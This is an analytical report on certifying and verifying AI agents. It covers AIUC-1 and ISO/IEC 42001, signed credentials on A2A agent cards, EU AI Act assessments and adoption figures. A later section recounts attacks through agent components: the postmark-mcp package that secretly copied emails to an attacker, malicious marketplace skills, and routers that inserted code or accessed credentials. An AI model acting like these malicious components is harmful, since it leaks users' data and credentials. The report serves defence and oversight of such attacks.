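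Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors also choose their own AIUC-1 auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. An auditor known for quick, easy audits may win more of that business than one that asks difficult questions.

According to Sigman's description, AIUC also helps vendors fix the gaps that it later tests. This probably makes the agents safer, but it also means that AIUC is partly judging its own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids them from offering consultancy on those systems.

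The outside auditor provides some independence. Schellman (2026) describes its own part as collecting evidence and writing the report, while AIUC runs the tests of how an agent behaves and issues the certificate. But those tests matter most to a client, and AIUC also decides who can audit. Sensiba received full accreditation only after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service.

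AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since the company itself would bear losses on certified agents. Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, finds this more convincing than a voluntary code of conduct, because somebody has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. Stan reports that customers who use a certified agent are insured through the Lloyd's of London market against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

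This is a good argument if AIUC pays a substantial share of the losses. Mindgard cites unnamed media reports that it does not. In that account, AIUC designs and prices the policies, a partner insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may rise with fewer losses. Mindgard also says the insurance is a separate product that companies may buy after certification, while Stan says the two come together. A client therefore has good reason to ask to see the policy before relying on it.

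Suppose a certified agent causes an insured loss of $1 million. An insurer that kept the whole risk would lose the full amount, while a company that received a tenth of the insurer's profit would lose $100,000 and would have to weigh that against the income from certifying more vendors. These figures are invented, but they show how much the reply depends on a contract that clients may not have seen.

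Insurance also gives the certifier little reason to look for failures that nobody notices. A wrong refund appears in somebody's accounts and leads to a claim, but a secret copy of the contract may never cost AIUC anything.

The conflict would be smaller if an outside body accredited the auditors and a separate company ran the tests. The AICPA partnership could be a step in that direction, since accountants already have rules on independence. But when Sensiba described the scheme in November 2026, after the partnership began, AIUC was still doing both. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can give many clients the same false confidence.

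An AIUC-1 certificate is still better evidence than a vendor's description, because somebody outside the vendor has attacked the agent and inspected its controls. But its value depends on details that only the audit report contains. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers should also look closely at the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements.

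### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A vendor can earn certification to this standard without anyone testing the agent a client wants to hire.

UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, states in its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) that its service does not certify any separate product, application or output. The certificate does not guarantee that a particular AI system is safe, legal or effective, and UL Solutions limits its liability to the fees the customer has paid.

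| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages its AI | A particular agent or group of agents |
| Main evidence | Policies, risk assessments and development records | Controls, code, logs and technical tests |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Usual validity | Three years | 12 months |
| Further checks | At least one audit a year | Technical tests at least every three months |
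| Change of AI model | Under UL Solutions' terms, the vendor must give notice before any change that could affect conformity | The vendor must approve and document the change |

A vendor that tests each update and records who approved it is less likely to release a broken summariser, and its records will help if something goes wrong. UL Solutions can ask for model validation records, visit the vendor's sites and make unannounced inspections. If the vendor fails to report a relevant change, the certificate becomes invalid.

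That rule is strict, but UL Solutions normally has to rely on the vendor to report the change. A certificate tied to a hash of the software would avoid this reliance.

Certification companies also offer certificates for individual AI products. UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) forbid customers to use the UL mark on a product that differs from the description on file. A client that sees a UL mark on the summariser's website therefore has to check whether it applies to the product or to the vendor's management system.

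Fieldguide and KPMG hold both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates. For the manufacturer, the most useful combination would be AIUC-1 or another certificate for the agent, ISO/IEC 42001 for how the vendor handles changes, and the legal department's own test of how well the agent reads contracts.

### How a certificate could travel with an agent card

Existing certificates mostly suit human buyers. Fin reports that certified companies receive a certificate, an audit report and a website badge. Since June 2026 they have also been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entry in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped develop the standard. A purchasing department can look up a vendor there, but the announcement from Cloud Security Alliance (2026) doesn't explain how quickly a mark disappears when a certificate lapses.

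A client agent choosing a summariser in a few seconds needs something software can check. AIUC suggests machine-readable records of an assessment could be easier to reuse and compare, though it wants them to stay optional. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, already has Verifiable Credentials, a general format for signed statements. A vendor could attach one to its agent card, much as Lotfi and colleagues propose for attestations of skills.

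The example below shows the information the summariser's credential would need. The field names are simplified and don't come from an existing standard for agents.

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://certifier.example",
  "standard": "Example Agent Standard, July 2026",
  "agent": {
    "name": "Clause Summariser",
    "version": "2.3.0",
    "cardKey": "sha256:...",
    "softwareHash": "sha256:..."
  },
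  "scope": {
    "task": "summarise-clauses",
    "languages": ["en"],
    "subcontracting": false
  },
  "lastTested": "2026-10-15",
  "validUntil": "2027-07-14",
  "status": "https://certifier.example/status",
  "report": "https://certifier.example/reports/4182",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

Before it sent the contract, the manufacturer's agent would have to make six checks:

1. **Issuer:** It finds the certifier's public key on its own list of trusted certifiers, not on the card, and tests the signature.
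2. **Agent:** It compares `cardKey` with the key that signed the agent card. Without this check, an impostor could copy an honest agent's certificate.
3. **Software:** It compares the version number and hash with those of the running agent, ideally using a signed report from the processor.
4. **Scope:** It checks that the certificate covers this job. A contract with an Italian annex would fail, because the certificate covers only English and doesn't allow the summariser to hire a translator.
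5. **Dates:** It checks the expiry date and the date of the latest test. Under a scheme with quarterly tests, it could refuse any agent whose last test was more than three months ago.
6. **Revocation:** It asks the certifier whether the certificate is still valid.

The last check could reveal to the certifier which agent the manufacturer is about to hire. A companion to the Verifiable Credentials format avoids this by having the certifier publish the status of many certificates as one long list of ones and zeros. The client downloads the whole list and looks up the agent's certificate itself. The client also needs a rule for when the list is unavailable. Refusing to hire is safer for a confidential contract, because otherwise an attacker could get a revoked agent accepted by blocking the download.

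Revocation works only if the certifier acts when it learns of a problem. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails one of AIUC's quarterly tests, and no stated grace period. A client therefore doesn't know whether an agent that fails loses its certificate the same day or keeps it while the vendor fixes the problem.

An agent can also change between tests. Suppose the summariser's vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, and the credential doesn't include a hash. At 10,000 tasks a day, the summariser could complete about 900,000 tasks before the next test. A hash would reveal the change, but the certifier would have to reissue the credential after every update.

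People in the legal department must still decide in advance which certifiers to trust, which standards are good enough for confidential contracts, and what to do about subcontractors. If they allowed the summariser to hire a certified translator, the summariser would have to make the same six checks, and the manufacturer would have to trust that the summariser had made them.

### Public rules in the United States and Singapore

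NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a US government programme for agents in February 2026. The programme, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

NIST began by asking for public comments on agent security and identity, and planned meetings from April about barriers to adoption in particular industries. Its design tenets for agent identity followed in October. These documents can guide vendors and certifiers, but NIST does not use them to certify agents. Mindgard speculates that NIST is the most likely to produce a rival to AIUC-1. A NIST standard would influence US agencies.

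Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority went further in giving practical advice about agents with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before using it, keep people accountable for its actions, test and monitor it, and tell users what they are responsible for. It is voluntary, so a vendor that claims to follow it may not have had an outside assessment.

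### The EU AI Act and agents that choose their own partners

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can put a "high-risk" AI system on the market. The assessment checks the system against the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need outside checks.

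The clause summariser probably isn't high-risk when it works for a manufacturer's legal department, so the manufacturer shouldn't expect it to have an assessment. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally need one. The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so clients need to check which dates are in force.

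A certificate from a notified body can last much longer than an AIUC-1 certificate. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*, a law firm's copy of the relevant article, gives a maximum of five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. The notified body can extend a certificate after another assessment.

These periods suit a system whose parts stay much the same. Suppose a provider assesses its recruitment agent in January, when the agent reads applications with one tool. In March the agent finds another company's personality-testing agent in a registry and starts using its scores. The January assessment describes the recruitment agent accurately, but it doesn't cover the scores that now affect who gets an interview.

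The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Replacing the agent's model could qualify. It is less clear whether adding a new partner does, because nobody has altered the recruitment agent's software. If every new partner counted, an agent that chose partners for each job might need several assessments a day.

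Assessing the limits on an agent's choices would be more practical than assessing every choice. AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, data, tools, partners and actions that an organisation has approved for a system. The recruitment agent's envelope might let it hire any certified translation agent but no agent that scores applicants. The assessor would test whether the agent stays within those limits, and a monitor outside the agent would block any attempt to cross them.

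The assessment could then remain useful when the agent hired a new translator, though it would still depend on the translator's own certificate. The assessor would also have to test the recruitment agent with both good and bad translations. If a provider wanted its agent to be free to hire anyone, the assessor would have no envelope to assess.

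## Is adoption running ahead of verification?

Agents that can hire anyone are a practical problem only if companies start using them faster than anybody can check them. Adoption counts can partly show whether this is happening, but "adoption" can mean that a company endorses a protocol, that a cloud platform supports it, that businesses use it for real work, or that agents take jobs from strangers on the open web. The figures for A2A drop sharply from each of these meanings to the next.

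| Meaning of adoption | Best figure for A2A | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Over 150 organisations | How many of them run A2A agents |
| Platform support | Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services | How many customers switch it on |
| Use in a company's own products | 5 of 22 large technology and AI companies | How much work passes through it |
| Production use by businesses | Several named industries, but no count | Almost everything |
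| Open-web use | 310 public agent cards | Whether anyone sends those agents work |

### From endorsement to real use

A2A had more than 50 supporting organisations at its launch in April 2025 and, according to Google, more than 100 two months later. The Linux Foundation (2026) counted over 150 in April 2026. The A2A Protocol project gave the same figure in August, so endorsements may have levelled off. A company can endorse A2A without running a single agent. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) still called A2A an emerging standard in August.

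Platform support matters more, because it makes A2A easy for many customers to use. Microsoft has built it into Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and Amazon Web Services has built it into Bedrock AgentCore Runtime. The Linux Foundation reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but does not say how many agents or tasks are involved.

Individual accounts suggest that much of this use stays inside one company. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's engineers built it from several specialised agents and adopted A2A when three of them had to move out of the main program. Eon therefore owns both the client and the remote agents.

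Other companies have barely started. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data describes users who are still building agents for single tasks. Emerton uses MCP heavily but A2A very little so far. Rijo (2026), in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, reports similarly limited adoption in online advertising, an industry that already buys and sells automatically. The judgement in the title is that of Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform.

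Lumar's *A2A agent card* rated adoption on the open web in July 2026 as "early pilots". Even the few public cards may attract no work, judging by llms.txt, a similar file that summarises a website for AI systems. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the number of these files on 3 million websites rose from 4,088 to 36,120 in a year. But when the search company Ahrefs examined server logs for May 2026, 97 per cent of llms.txt files had received no requests.

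Traffic figures, by contrast, can overstate how much agents hire each other. The security company DataDome recorded 17.7 billion requests from AI agents between April and June 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Most came from Meta's crawlers, which collect text for training and for answering questions rather than hire other agents.

### Where "5 of 22" comes from

The figure of 5 in 22 AI firms appears in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a November explainer (Rijo, 2026). It matches the totals in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), which counted protocols as a side task in an October audit of privacy settings.

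The 22 companies are the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies on a Forbes list, and two more developers of popular chatbots, xAI and DeepSeek. "AI firms" describes them loosely, since they include the chipmakers TSMC and SK Hynix. Four of the 22 had no public AI product to audit, so 5 of 18 would also be a fair figure.

Kochar and colleagues judged protocol use from public documents such as developer guides and code repositories. They separated companies that use a protocol in their own products from those whose models merely work with it through a partner's platform or third-party software.

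| Protocol | Use it in their own products | Use or support it in any way |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 16 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| A2A | 5 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

The five appear to be Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Databricks. The study also lists Samsung, citing a research post about 6G networks, but the totals for both protocols add up only if Samsung is left out. Kochar and colleagues describe the evidence for A2A at Databricks as minimal. Anthropic and OpenAI both use MCP in their own products but not A2A.

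The sample leaves out five of A2A's founding members (Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow), so it probably understates use among companies that sell business software. It also can't represent the companies that would hire agents, such as the manufacturer. Its most useful result is that three times as many companies use MCP as A2A, since both counts cover the same companies and were made in the same way.

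### Faster growth in tools and skills

By early 2026, MCP had more than 10,000 active servers and its software kits had 97 million downloads a month, according to Acharya and Gupta. There are fewer users than downloads, since an automated system can fetch the same kit many times a day.

Acharya and Gupta also summarise a more informative study by Stein, who tracked 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories from November 2024 to February 2026. Two thirds of the tools were for software development, and these accounted for 90 per cent of server downloads. The share of "action" tools, which can change something outside the agent, rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the period. Because a faulty action tool can delete a calendar rather than just misreport what is in it, the possible harm has grown faster than the number of tools.

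Downloadable skills have spread even more quickly. Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of the same marketplace, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough crawl. If all 58,000 additional skills were new, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about six years of full-time work. By March 2026, a wider count across three platforms and the code-sharing site GitHub had reached 238,180.

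There seems to be no public survey of agents that hire other companies' agents, and the two surveys described here don't cover them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, in which 57 per cent of professionals reported having agents in production. Vibe Agent Making's *A2A at One Year* (2026) cites a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 technology leaders, in which only 6 per cent trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. Both results can be true, because a company can use an agent to draft emails without trusting it to pay suppliers.

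### How much verification is in use?

Counts of verification are much scarcer, and most of those that exist come from small samples or interested parties.

| Check | Best available count |
|---|---|
| Signatures on agent cards | No neutral count |
| Certification | At least seven companies named as holding AIUC-1 certificates, but no reliable total |
| Monitoring during the work | No count of monitored agents |
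| Independent tests of listed agents | No general count |

*Your Agent Card is Naked* (Pico, 2026) claimed in May that every agent card in production was unsigned. Pico works on AgentLair, which offers trust tools for agents, so the claim is also a sales argument. Pico later graded 18 public cards in *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, and only AgentLair's own card did not get an F. The grade included evidence of an agent's behaviour, for which A2A has no standard field, so a card could follow the specification fully and still lose marks.

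A neutral count of signed cards would be easy to make, because a card either has a `signatures` field or doesn't. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues have 310 cards but don't report how many were signed. Counting how many clients check the signatures would be harder, because the checks happen on the clients' own computers.

For monitoring, the nearest thing to a count is the number of products that offer suitable controls. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products and found settings of this kind:

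| Setting | Products that offer it, of the 28 where it applies |
|---|---|
| Limit the apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach | 21 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 |

The numbers for the first two settings are encouraging, but the researchers didn't test whether the settings worked, and nobody has published how many customers turn them on. The settings also control only a user's own agent, so they wouldn't let the manufacturer watch the clause summariser, which runs on the vendor's computers.

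Independent testing of listed agents looks rarer still. agentpeering's *State of A2A* (2026) reported that its registry had 56 public agents in April, none of them verified. The registry had added the agents itself and was waiting for their owners to claim them, so "verified" seems to refer more to ownership than to ability. In the skill marketplaces that Pandey and colleagues studied, few authors declared any permissions, and nothing checked those declarations against the files.

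Without counts of tested agents, nobody can calculate what share of working agents have passed an independent test, so any precise claim about the size of the gap between adoption and verification is a guess. The lack of counts doesn't prove that agents go unchecked, because a company that tests a vendor's agent before signing a contract has no reason to publish the result.

### What unverified components have done

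The clearest case of harm involves a tool, the postmark-mcp package, which handled outgoing email for agents. It behaved correctly for fifteen releases before its publisher added one line that secretly copied every email to an attacker. The package had reached hundreds of organisations by the time it was removed, according to Lotfi, Karim and colleagues.

The first fifteen releases were harmless, so testing any of them would have found nothing wrong. A good reputation would have made the attack worse by attracting more users. Approval tied to a hash of the package would have lapsed at the sixteenth release, and a monitor that could see the outgoing email might have detected the extra recipient. The agent's log would probably have shown only an ordinary request to send a message.

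Anyone who installed the package could at least have read the added line. If the clause summariser's vendor made a similar change on its own computers, no client could see it.

Evidence from skill marketplaces is broader but harder to interpret. One study cited by Pandey and colleagues examined 31,132 skills without running them and found signs of likely malicious intent in about one in twenty. Pandey and colleagues' own scanner flagged a similar share of the skills it examined as threats. But Liu and colleagues, whom they also cite, collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of the total.

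The true rate could lie between those figures. Scanners raise false alarms, and Pandey and colleagues had not finished checking their flagged listings by hand. But Liu and colleagues ran fewer than one skill in twenty, and a malicious skill may do nothing suspicious during a short test. When Pandey and colleagues' reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen listings that the scanner had marked benign, they found no missed threats. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as about 2.1 per cent.

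All these figures count dangerous files, so they don't show how many victims there were. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues also cite 99 publicly catalogued security flaws related to MCP in 2025, but such a total can rise because researchers look harder, even if software hasn't got worse.

Intermediaries can cause harm too. Some companies send their agents' requests through a router, a service that passes each request to a cheaper or faster AI model. Kochar and colleagues report tests of 428 routers, found mostly through Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine inserted malicious code, and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. The researchers could detect this access because they controlled the credentials, but an ordinary customer might never connect a stolen password with the router.

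None of these cases involved an agent that hired a stranger's agent through A2A. That could mean such harm is rare, such hiring is rare, or clients don't notice when it goes wrong. The low figures for open-web use make the second explanation likely, but the third remains possible because execution is opaque.

### The case that the gap is dangerous

Companies have strong reasons to connect first and check later. Schlosser estimates that custom connections for advertising deals take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. This is one executive's estimate, but even half that saving would be attractive. The company gets the saving as soon as it connects. Verification costs money immediately, while its benefit is preventing leaks that might happen later, and customers and business partners receive part of that benefit.

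Optional safeguards make the problem worse because, as Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out, an agent can't assume that its counterpart uses them. For example, if few vendors sign their cards, a client that insists on signatures has few agents to choose from. But a vendor gains little by signing if few clients insist on it. Each side can reasonably wait for the other, even if both would be better off with signatures.

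The web had a similar problem with privacy. P3P let websites publish their data practices in a form that software could read, much as an agent card publishes an agent's skills. Kochar and colleagues attribute its failure to a lack of enforcement. Do Not Track, a browser signal for refusing tracking, relied on websites to regulate themselves and failed for the same reason. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in some US states. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions, and compliance is slowly improving.

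Early choices are also hard to reverse. API Evangelist's survey appeared five months after version 1.0 of A2A, and most of the agent cards in it were unreadable to a client that follows the standard. The few organisations with readable cards scored lower on the general quality of their public interfaces than 41 that got their cards wrong, so the problem isn't confined to careless companies. The unreadable cards show what can happen when a standard changes after people have started using it. If A2A made signatures compulsory once thousands of companies depended on unsigned cards, those connections would break unless it allowed a long list of exceptions. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues cite Microsoft's advice to design such protections into agents instead of adding them later.

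### The case that the gap is small

If most agents work inside a single company, counts of signed cards and certificates leave out the most important checks. Eon's engineers can read the code of every agent they built, examine its logs and switch it off. A manufacturer that hires a vendor under contract can demand an audit or sue. Neither company needs a public certificate, so the lack of one isn't evidence of recklessness.

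Even in internal use, Eon found that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. The same gaps in authority and evidence cause problems between parties that don't know each other. But a company that controls both ends can fill these gaps with its own additions, and Eon's engineers would choose A2A again.

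Buyers' caution may also limit the gap between adoption and verification. If only 6 per cent of technology leaders trust agents with core processes, the rest are presumably keeping them away from work where a failure would be expensive. On this view, buyers are sensibly waiting for verification, which is why there are few public agent cards. The argument is good for confidential contracts, because somebody in a legal department has to decide to send them to an agent. It is weaker for tools and skills, which a single developer can install in a minute without asking anybody.

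The remaining argument is that a standard written before people know how they will use agents may protect against the wrong things. Advertising has two rival agent protocols, and a safeguard built for one may be useless if the industry chooses the other. How agents identify themselves is equally unsettled. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, October 2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card" that would state the identity, purpose and cryptographic keys of an automated visitor to a website. This is a different document from A2A's agent card. A company that built its checks around either card today might have to rebuild them.

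This is a reason to delay detailed rules for testing a clause summariser. It hardly justifies leaving signatures optional, because signing is an old technique and a signed card is useful whichever tests people later attach to it.

Adoption is very probably ahead of verification for MCP tools and downloadable skills, since listings have multiplied within months, nobody checks most of their declared permissions, and at least one malicious package reached hundreds of organisations. For agents that hire strangers' agents, there is still very little adoption or verification, and nobody has the figures to show which is growing faster. But MCP had 177,000 tools about fifteen months after its release, so a small gap between adoption and verification in A2A could become a large one before the next round of surveys.

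### Signs that the gap is widening or closing

A rising number of certificates wouldn't be enough to show progress. Suppose 10 per cent of the agents that accept outside work have passed an independent test. If the number of such agents doubles every quarter while the number of tested ones grows by half, the tested share after a year is:

10% × (1.5 / 2)⁴ ≈ 3.2%

If the number of tested agents grew fivefold while the total number of agents grew fifteenfold, certifiers could truthfully announce record growth, but a client picking an agent at random would be a third as likely as before to get a tested one. A useful indicator therefore has to measure checks as a share of use.

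| Indicator | Latest figure | Gap widening if | Gap closing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of public agent cards with a valid signature | No neutral count | New cards are mostly unsigned | Most new cards are signed, and clients reject the rest |
| Tasks that agents send to other companies' agents | No count | They grow faster than independent tests | Tests keep pace |
| Action tools as a share of MCP tools | 65% in February 2026 | The share rises and listings remain untested | Marketplaces test action tools before listing them |
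| Skills that declare their permissions | 770 of 6,061 | Declarations remain rare or unchecked | Marketplaces compare them with the files |
| Time from a malicious release to its removal | No regular measure | Attacks last longer or reach more users | Marketplaces remove them within hours |

Researchers could collect some of these figures with little effort. Repeating the crawl for agent cards every six months would show how many exist and how many are signed. Repeating Kochar and colleagues' audit would show whether more large companies use A2A in their own products.

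The number of tasks that agents do for other organisations is the most important figure and the hardest to get, because only the companies that run the agents and the cloud platforms that host them can see it. A count of published agent cards is a poor substitute, as the llms.txt files showed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could each publish the number of A2A tasks that one customer's agents send to another's, without naming the customers.

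Another early sign could come from the A2A protocol. Version 1.1 had reached the release-candidate stage, the last step before a final version, by November 2026, according to Rijo's explainer. If a coming version requires clients to check signatures, or gives skills a standard place for an outside evaluator's statement, every new agent will start with better defaults. If both remain optional, large customers will have to push for them by refusing to hire agents without them.
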